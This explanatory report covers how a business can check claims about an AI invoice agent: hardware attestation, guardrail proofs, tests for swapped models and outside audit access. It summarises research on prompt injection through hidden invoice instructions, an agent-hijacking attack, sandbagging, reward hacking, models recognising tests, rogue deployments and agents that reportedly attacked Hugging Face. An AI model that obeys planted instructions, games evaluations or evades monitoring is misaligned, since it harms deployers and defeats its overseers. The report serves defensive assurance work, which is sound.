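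Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the exchange with a signed record of an agent's action attached to the report. The verifier accepted a valid report with a fresh nonce and flagged a mismatch when Sokolov changed the hash that stood for the model. It rejected an old report replayed against a new nonce and a forged action record attached to a genuine report. Sokolov used an emulated chip and an invented record, so the experiment shows that the procedure works as designed but did not test how well real hardware resists attack. The procedure also would not show that the agent's log contains every action, which is a problem for monitoring.

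### What a match proves

If the hardware is sound, a match proves that the measured files are identical to the approved ones. But a hash carries no information about what the files do, so a provider can obtain a valid attestation for an agent that pays any fraudster who asks. Otsuka and colleagues argue more generally that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input.

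The value of a match therefore depends on what somebody already knows about the approved version. If an examiner tested that version in January, a match in March gives the deployer a reason to keep relying on January's result. If nobody tested it, the match shows only that the agent has not changed.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives users evidence that an agent's guardrail is running. A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks the ones it classifies as unsafe. Users normally have to take the developer's word that it runs. In this system, the developer puts a public guardrail in an *enclave*, an isolated part of the machine that the hardware protects and measures, and then loads the private agent inside the enclave. With each answer, the user can get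 a signed report containing the hash of the guardrail program and the hash of the question and answer.

The researchers changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. The user's check detected every change. Running inside the enclave made responses about 34% slower on average, and the machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small ordinary one used for comparison.

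One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On the researchers' test data, it caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false. A user could therefore have valid cryptographic proof that the guardrail checked an answer, even if it wrongly passed that answer. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also keep trying ways to get past it until one works. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a guarantee of safety.

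Attestation is much more useful when the measured program is simple enough to read. Suppose the provider's machine holds the credentials for the agent's bank account, and a short program on it releases a payment only if the recipient's account number is on a list the wholesaler has signed. The wholesaler reads the program, computes its hash, and checks every morning that this program is running and that nothing else can use the credentials. It then has good reason to believe that the agent cannot pay an unlisted account, however badly the model behaves. A deployer that holds the credentials itself could run the same program on its own server and would not need attestation.

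### What usually lies outside the measurement

An agent changes as it works, and a measurement covers only what the designers chose to include, which can leave out the model itself. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the enclave contained the guardrail and the agent's software, but the agent sent its questions to GPT-5.1 over the internet. The public code shows which service the agent calls, but users must decide for themselves whether to trust that service.

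Prompts and tool definitions are easier to include in an attestation. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design that refuses to run an agent unless its model, listed tools and system prompt hash match the approved versions. The checks run only in a simulation, as simple comparisons inside one program, so no hardware signs anything. They also leave out the surrounding software and the machine. If a request later passes to an agent in another organisation, such as when an invoice agent asks a second agent to look up a supplier, nothing rechecks that second agent.

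*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) suggests fixing the whole set of tools before a session starts, so that the first measurement can include it. The deployer could then confirm that the agent has exactly the tools it claims. The proposal would not show that the tools are safe together, since a tool that reads email and a tool that makes payments may each be harmless until one agent has both. It also works only for agents that never acquire a tool during a session.

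Even a complete list of tools leaves out the systems those tools call. The measurement can cover the definition of a "look up supplier" tool, which tells the model what the tool does and what to send it. But if the tool calls a database on another company's server, that company can change the answers without changing the definition. Similarly, if the agent saved a false note to its memory in February saying that a supplier has new bank details, measuring the program that stores notes won't reveal the error.

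The measurement also excludes invoices, because they arrive after it is taken. This is the most serious omission for the wholesaler, whose claim is specifically about invoices that contain instructions. The agent could obey a hostile invoice without any change to its weights, prompt or tools, so all the hashes would still match.

### The hardware and whoever holds it

A chip's signature can be no more trustworthy than the chip, its manufacturer's certificates and the security of its location. Sokolov observes that hardware attestation changes what must be trusted but does not remove the need for trust. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken this hardware's guarantees, and Intel and AMD, which make the processors, say their products are not designed to withstand such attacks.

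That position makes the machine's location part of the evidence. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may want to accept only particular machines in a secure place, rather than every genuine chip from the manufacturer. A deployer using attestation to check a provider should ask whether the provider can touch the hardware. A machine in a large cloud company's data centre, where the staff have no stake in the agent, is better evidence than one in the provider's office. The deployer would still be trusting the cloud company, sometimes for more than physical security. Jin and colleagues, for example, relied on Amazon's software to measure the enclave correctly.

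The verifier's independence also matters. Birkholz and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a machine obtains a verdict from a verifier and shows it to relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. A relying party can instead receive the raw report and send it to a verifier it chooses. If the provider runs the verifier and also supplies the reference values, the wholesaler learns only that the provider's software matches what the provider says it should be.

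### Running the tests inside attested hardware

When an outsider tests a provider's agent, the provider usually wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the outsider wants to keep the test questions secret because a provider that sees them can train the model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send the weights and questions to an enclave that neither controls.

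Each side first checks the enclave's signed report. The provider then sends the encrypted weights, and the examiner sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the weights, the program and the questions, and publishes it in a public log. When customers later use the model, another enclave compares the weights with the published hash and does not start if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score. If this works, the customer gets a test result the provider could not have invented and a reason to believe that it applies to the model in use, both of which the wholesaler lacks.

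The prototype ran three standard tests of 500 questions each on Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters. The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers had to compress the weights. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At that speed, a payment that needed 1,000 tokens would take about nine minutes. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 for every 100,000 tokens, about twice as much as on an ordinary processor and 48 times as much as on the GPU.

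Much of this overhead comes from the older hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support attestation to reduce it to about five times. PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of less than 11% for common operations on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Its system uses the hardware to attest to properties of a model or its data, during both training and use. The two figures cover different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but overhead looks like a weaker objection than it did in 2025.

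The 2025 design still has another weakness. It lets a provider test a compressed model and deploy the full one, assuming that the compressed model is a valid approximation. The 7.5-point gap in the prototype suggests that the two can differ noticeably, although some of the gap came from a shorter limit on the model's input. A deployer should ask for a test of the weights it will use. The prototype also tested a bare model with written questions. Testing the invoice agent would require the enclave to hold the harness, the prompt and a simulated bank as well, and the examiner would still have to think of the right hostile invoices.

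### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

If a provider offers no hardware report, a deployer might still learn something from the model's answers. Researchers have tried to identify a model from its answers alone.

Sellers sometimes deliver the wrong model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models, whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 of the models sold by three popular resellers by comparing patterns in the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed this identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

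The study provides little evidence about official sellers, because the researchers chose resellers that hide where their service comes from. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a matching fingerprint is evidence but not proof of which model answered, and that a reseller can pass today and switch models tomorrow. For a deployer, though, the study shows a gap in the provider's declaration, because a provider that buys its model from a cheap reseller may sincerely name the wrong one.

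A dishonest seller can also make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers sellers who compress the model, recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model, or mix in a cheaper model at random. Tests based on the text of the answers caught some of these tricks and missed others. Tests that used the probabilities the model assigned to its words offered stronger guarantees, but many sellers do not reveal those probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires test questions that look like ordinary traffic, so the seller cannot pick them out.

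Honest sellers cause a further difficulty, because they run the same model with different settings. One may let it choose its words more freely, and another may add a standard prompt. A test that treats every difference as a swap will accuse them all. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. The tester needs a copy of the weights of the model that the seller claims to provide. For each token in an answer, that copy gives a surprise *s*, which is high if the model considered the token unlikely. The tester subtracts *H*, the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and adds up the differences over the answer. Dividing by the spread that chance would produce gives a score:

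*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance of the surprise at each token. Answers from the claimed model should score near zero, and another model's answers may contain words that raise the score. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the tester adjusts the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its word choices are, until the batch's scores centre on zero. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. The seller fails if there are more of these than the genuine model produces under a range of 16 to 19 honest settings.

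The company tried this on 26 services that it had reason to consider honest. With 200 questions, the test wrongly flagged the worst-affected service 6.9% of the time. To measure detection, the company replaced a tenth of the genuine model's answers with another model's, in 16 combinations of models and settings. The test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of them, with a median of 99%. A batch of 200 questions cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. Two earlier methods, including the rank-based test, detected none of the swaps in the comparison, although TokenRhythm adapted them itself and had an interest in the outcome.

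With ordinary user settings, when a tenth of the answers came from the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the test never detected the substitution, even with 400 questions. When a different company served the same older release, the test caught it 69% of the time with 200 questions. A provider that quietly stays on last year's model may therefore escape detection. The test can also raise false alarms. If the chance of one were 6.9% per test and the errors were independent, a deployer that tested monthly would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A failed test is therefore a reason to question the seller and test again before accusing anyone.

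Deployers can't use this method on most opaque agents, because they have no copy of a closed model's weights and see payments and summaries rather than the model's raw answers. A provider that builds its agent on an open model could use the method to test its own supplier and show the deployer the results.

### The wholesaler's case

The table lists what each kind of attestation could settle about the invented invoice agent.

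| Attestation | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's signed letter | Which version the provider says is in service | Whether the provider is right |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report that includes processing integrity | Whether the provider's controls over processing, such as approval of changes, worked in the sampled cases | Changes after the period; how the agent treats a hostile invoice |
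| ISAE 3000 report on one month's payments | Whether those payments matched the supplier list, in an accountant's opinion | Later months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the provider has a working procedure for managing AI risks | How this agent behaves |
| Remote attestation of the model, prompt, harness and tools | Whether the loaded version is the tested one | Whether that version keeps the rule; false notes in memory; the invoices themselves |
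| Evaluation inside attested hardware | How the tested version scored on the examiner's hostile invoices | Attacks that the examiner did not think of |
| Substitution test | Nothing, because the model is closed | Which model is answering |

The ISAE 3000 report would be the most direct evidence about past payments, but the wholesaler can get nearly the same evidence by writing a short program to check its bank statement. An accountant's opinion would mainly help the wholesaler convince someone else, such as a lender.

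To check how the agent handles hostile invoices, the wholesaler would need both an attested evaluation and remote attestation. An examiner could test the agent in an enclave on the 300 or so hostile invoices that the wholesaler is unlikely to receive in normal business. If the agent resisted them all, the wholesaler could rely on that result until the provider changed the agent. Regular remote attestation would show whether the agent still matched the tested version, and the wholesaler would repeat the test after a mismatch.

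In the invented case, the provider offers neither. It holds the credentials for the agent's bank account and has no attested program to check payments. It sends a Type 2 report on security and availability, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Type 2 report gives the wholesaler some reason to think an intruder would have trouble altering the agent's prompt. All three entries under "evidence missing" stay on the worksheet.

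### Signs of an empty attestation

Some attestations offer so little that a deployer should give them no weight for the claim at hand. The signs are usually visible before anyone studies the technical details:

- The provider shows a badge or a summary and will not release the report, even under a confidentiality agreement.
- The scope names a different product, or the company's offices, or everything except the supplier of the model.
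- The report is a Type 1, or its period ended long ago and the provider has covered the time since with a letter of its own.
- The hardware measures a container (the package in which the software arrives), and the weights, prompt and tools load afterwards from somewhere else.
- The provider writes the reference values, runs the verifier and keeps the measured program secret, so that nobody outside can say what the matching hash stands for.
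- Nothing happens after a mismatch. If the wholesaler's system goes on sending invoices, the daily check is a formality.

For a hardware report, the deployer can also ask for a demonstration like the one Jin and colleagues ran on their own system. The provider changes one character of the system prompt on a spare copy of the agent, and the deployer checks whether its own verifier detects the change. If the report still matches, the measurement does not cover the prompt.

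## External audit access: what an outside examiner can test

The accountant's report and the certificate the wholesaler received from its provider do not cover how the agent treats a hostile invoice. An outside examiner could test that directly if the provider allowed it. The terms of access vary widely, so two providers may both advertise an independent evaluation even if one examiner had only a customer's login and the other spent months in the provider's offices.

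### What each level of access opens

For years, outsiders mostly tested AI models the way customers use them, by sending text and reading the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that examiners also need access to the model's internals and information about how its developer trained, tested and deployed it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users.

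With *query-only*, or black-box, access, the examiner sends inputs to the finished agent and observes what it does. An examiner could send the invoice agent 300 invoices with hidden instructions and count the wrong payments. That would show how often the agent breaks the rule on those invoices, but not why it keeps the rule on the others. The model may have detected the instruction and ignored it, a filter may have removed the text first, or the PDF reader may have missed the small print. In that last case, installing a better PDF reader could expose the model to attacks it has never faced.

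Partial or *grey-box* access would help distinguish these explanations. The provider may show the examiner the model's reasoning text, which many models write before they act, or the probability it gives each possible next word. The provider may also let the examiner switch off the filters or compare several versions. If the agent starts paying fraudsters once the filters are off, the wholesaler learns that it was relying on the filters, not the model's judgement, to prevent those payments. Reasoning text is an incomplete account of what the model computes, so an incriminating passage is stronger evidence than the absence of one.

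Full access to the weights, called *white-box* access, lets the examiner run a copy of the model and read its internal activity. The examiner can also search automatically for inputs that make a forbidden payment more likely, or retrain the copy to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions do not reveal. White-box access is the best available way to look for worst-case behaviour, but it can't rule out a hidden trigger in a large model.

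From documents, code and staff, an examiner can learn things that can't be learned from the model itself, such as which version is in service, who may change the system prompt, and which test results the provider left out of its summary. This access doesn't require the weights. The wholesaler might prefer it because two of the three items missing from its worksheet are the version in use and the provider's own test results, which it can't get by running test invoices.

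### Exercises with a planted fault

Researchers can measure how much access helps an examiner by planting a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes one such exercise, run by Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used during its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

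This supports Casper's argument, but only one team had query-only access, so differences in skill or luck could explain its failure. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which mattered more. A deployer that negotiates for access to the weights alone might not get the same benefit.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 models. The models did not disclose the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model, especially those that used other models to generate varied questions. Some tools that worked well when tested on their own did not help the agent.

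*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that only queried the models failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker one. Retraining a model on even a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but this was an unreliable way to detect underperformance because it sometimes improved honest models too.

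Access to the weights therefore seems to help when the examiner has a good method for using them, but such methods are still immature. If a provider hands over its weights, the examiner can't blame a poor audit on not having them, but a buyer still needs to know what the examiner did with the weights.

### What access changed in real tests

The test closest to the wholesaler's problem involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to the agent, studied how its parts fitted together, and later attacked the released version. CAISI's testers found two new security flaws, which they first thought nobody could exploit. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which uses planted text to take over an agent,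 and this worked about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

An examiner with a fixed list of hostile prompts would probably have missed this attack, because it needed knowledge of the whole system and several attempts. It is harder to say how much the early access contributed, since no second team tried without it. The account also comes from OpenAI, which had already dealt with the flaws and could present the episode as a success.

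Access to transcripts can change an evaluation's result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the research organisation METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. An examiner who had received only the scores would have reported the 13-hour estimate.

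Test results also depend on how much effort the examiner can put in. In a cyber test by AISI that OpenAI cites, raising the limit on the model's input and output from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Tests of defences have the same problem. A wholesaler that reads "no successful attacks" should ask how many attempts the examiner made, and whether the examiner could adjust each attack after the last one failed, as fraudsters can.

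### When a model recognises the test

An examiner's clean result is weaker evidence if the model could tell the test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better.

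Evidence that a model recognised a test does not prove that it behaved differently as a result. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly: a high score might lead the model's developer to remove the ability or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning text showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. The scores alone would have looked reassuring, but the reasoning text shows that the model may have answered honestly because it suspected a test.

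The system card Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 provides more direct evidence. Researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. An outside examiner who can only query the model cannot run this experiment.

If the wholesaler's agent can recognise tests, 300 resisted invoices are weaker evidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the examiner reads the reasoning text and finds signs of suspicion in 52% of the runs, as in Apollo's samples, the remaining 144 runs support a bound of only about 2.1%. That bound may still be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. An examiner without the reasoning text would not know to make this correction.

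The best remedy is to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. The wholesaler could open a bank account in its own name, leave it off the supplier list, and have an examiner send invoices with hidden instructions to pay small sums into that account. The invoices would arrive through the usual mailbox among thousands of real ones. If the agent obeyed, the money would move between the wholesaler's own accounts. The staff who pursue irregular payments, or at least their manager, would need to know about the test, and the provider would have to agree to it.

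### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. The levels combine access with time, staff and methods. They wrote the scale for audits of companies that develop the most capable models, not firms that build invoice agents on top of those models.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can miss |
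|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with reasoning text, word probabilities and the option to switch off filters; a few internal documents | Private tests, limited attempts to break safeguards, interviews with key staff | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internals of key systems; sample logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checking that the audited model is the one in service | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
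| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, internal communications about safety, and any relevant employee | Following major decisions as they happen; automated detection of changes | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Hardware attestation; several independent teams; unannounced visits | Evasion techniques that no designer foresaw |

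AAL-1 audits are possible now. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and think AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible during 2027 if companies and funders invest soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but stress that these estimates are very uncertain.

The scale is most useful for showing what a favourable conclusion does not cover. At AAL-1, an auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. For the invoice agent, an honest AAL-1 conclusion would be something like "in three weeks, we found no hidden instruction that made the agent pay an unlisted account". The provider's salespeople might shorten this to "independently audited", which a buyer could easily take to mean AAL-3.

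The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would presumably do more of this work under the plan. That does not make the levels wrong, and each author may not agree with every claim. But the proposal has had little practical testing so far, and a buyer should not give an AAL number the same weight as an established accounting opinion.

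### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead the reader. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, meaning a conclusion about the whole drawn from a part, and they describe four forms of it.

Of these, *configuration drift* matters most to a deployer. It occurs when the provider changes the prompt, tools or other settings around the model after the audit. Suppose an examiner tests the invoice agent in January and it resists every attack. In February, customers ask for a tool that reads web links in invoices, and the provider adds it. A fraudster can now put the hostile instruction on a linked web page. The examiner's report is still accurate for the agent as it was in January, but it doesn't cover this attack.

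If the provider had a 10% chance of changing something important each week, there would be about a 25% chance that the tested configuration was still in service after 13 weeks. The wholesaler would probably learn of only some of the changes.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit should list the conditions on which its conclusions depend, and that the conclusions should lapse when any of those conditions changes. An auditor would review slow-moving matters, such as who approves releases, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would check continuously for configuration changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to invalidate a result. A deployer can settle this for itself by listing in advance which changes would invalidate one. The wholesaler might list any change to the model, prompt, tools or PDF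 reader, and treat the January result as expired after any of them.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when an auditor examines a company's best-behaved or most visible system and readers of the audit apply the result to the company's other systems. For example, the provider may have an audited edition of its agent for banks but rent the wholesaler a cheaper edition that runs on a smaller model.

Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, as with an agent that has both an email tool and a payment tool. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls can keep a worrying model low-risk. A deployer therefore needs a test of the assembled agent, including the wholesaler's own accounting system or a good copy of it.

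Lastly, an auditor may test only the security of the customer-facing product when the provider's internal systems are more exposed. A well-defended customer login does not protect against an intruder who can alter the agent's prompt from inside the provider's network.

### METR's report on four developers

The terms on which outside examiners work are rarely public, but METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has published more about its own than most. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

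Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and said it knew of no other important omissions.

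Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. There is no sign that one did, but a company with bad results would have had the most reason to withdraw, so a report produced under this rule may make the industry look better than it is.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An examiner that takes no fee may still depend on the company for future access. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

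METR did not have the same freedom to publish in all its later work. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement. It had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning text, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report so that readers could allow for it.

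### Two short visits to OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit then investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, and six in total after being invited back twice. They had access to important records but not enough time to read them, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' work often lacked key details or was wrong.

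CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The two examiners could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

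OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the examiners could not independently disclose that it had done so. That restriction is worse for readers than the redaction itself, because they cannot tell which conclusions lost their evidence. If the examiners could say that a passage supporting their second conclusion had been removed, readers could discount that conclusion.

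### The embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for such assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

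On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI chose all four and agreed the terms with each. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reproduces much of OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's account of its terms. Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

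| Assessor | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may have confidential information redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Study of models' internals during training, to find and correct faults | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
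| METR | Search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with freedom to set priorities inside the agreed limits; a second assessment still under discussion | Subject to the general process under which OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

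Transluce has published the most complete audit terms. It accepts no payment for its pilot with OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. In return, Transluce may publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

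Apollo's terms for interviews are stricter. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or rumour. But a statement published because OpenAI attested to it is still a provider's declaration, even in an outside examiner's report, so readers need to know which statements Apollo established independently.

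### Why companies set limits, and what critics object to

An examiner who sees a company's secrets, such as source code or unreleased models, could leak them or have them stolen. Reuters, cited by CNA, reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Brundage and colleagues, who favour deep access, add that privacy and export laws can restrict what an examiner may see. They suggest monitored devices, isolated rooms and examiners who each see only part of the material, measures companies already use when they inspect a competitor's books before a merger.

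OpenAI also argues that the practice is new. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors may ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI says the access will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", in an announcement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

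Critics mainly object that OpenAI promised more. Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, said the company had overpromised in September and wanted to withdraw the promise quietly. He was one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. The three know the arrangements from the inside, but they are in dispute with the company.

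The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. These limits do not necessarily spoil the assessments. Six weeks and a selection of tests may be enough to judge whether those tests are any good, but not whether OpenAI is safe, and Transluce does not claim otherwise.

The objection about scope seems stronger. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed. A company that chooses the questions can obtain four honest reports and still avoid the subject it least wants to discuss. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, goes further and argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine. Few audits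 in any industry would fully meet that standard, but regulators and professional rules in other industries limit how much the audited company can decide.

### Who pays the examiner

An examiner paid by the provider has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues insist that payment must never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still worry about losing future work. They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client, and people who move between the company and an audit firm to wait before working on an audit. In other fields, it is a warning sign when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. That threshold might be hard to apply when only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

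They also call for other ways to fund audits, so that auditors do not depend directly on the companies they audit. For example, a group of deployers could hire the examiner, whose next job would then depend on satisfying clients who want to know about faults. The provider would still control access, so it could reward a lenient examiner by allowing another visit. A buyer should ask who paid the examiner, who chose them, and who decides whether they may return.

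### What an ordinary deployer can obtain

The wholesaler pays €240,000 a year for its agent and cannot place assessors in anyone's offices. The November assessments will be of little use to it because they cover training, internal use and the quality of OpenAI's tests, not whether an invoice agent built by another firm pays fraudsters. Its practical options are to join a shared audit, commission its own test, or read a summary of someone else's report.

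In a shared audit, one examiner works for many customers. Brundage and colleagues see this as a way for organisations without technical expertise to rely on a common assessment. Their lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit is $300,000, which is more than the wholesaler spends on the agent in a year, but 30 customers could pay $10,000 each. The examiner could inspect the model, prompt and harness the customers share, and perhaps the provider's records of changes. The audit wouldn't cover what differs between customers, such as the wholesaler's supplier list and accounting system. It would also need the provider's cooperation, which customers are more likely to get if all 30 ask together.

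A commissioned test is narrower and can check the wholesaler's claim directly. In the invented case, the provider refuses to show its prompt, weights or reasoning text, but lets an examiner query a spare copy of the agent connected to a simulated bank. The wholesaler hires a security firm for €40,000. The firm writes 300 hostile invoices, varying where the instructions are hidden, the language and the excuse for the payment, and mixes them with ordinary ones. The agent pays none of the fraudulent accounts.

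This is the wholesaler's first evidence of how the agent handles hostile invoices it hasn't seen before. It suggests a failure rate below about 1% for attacks like those the firm devised. Without the agent's reasoning text, the wholesaler can't tell whether the agent recognised the test. It also doesn't know whether the spare copy matches the agent in service. Sending a few invoices through the real mailbox, with the wholesaler's own unlisted account as the target, would help answer both questions. If the agent obeys one of those after resisting 300 in the laboratory, something differs between the laboratory test and the live one.

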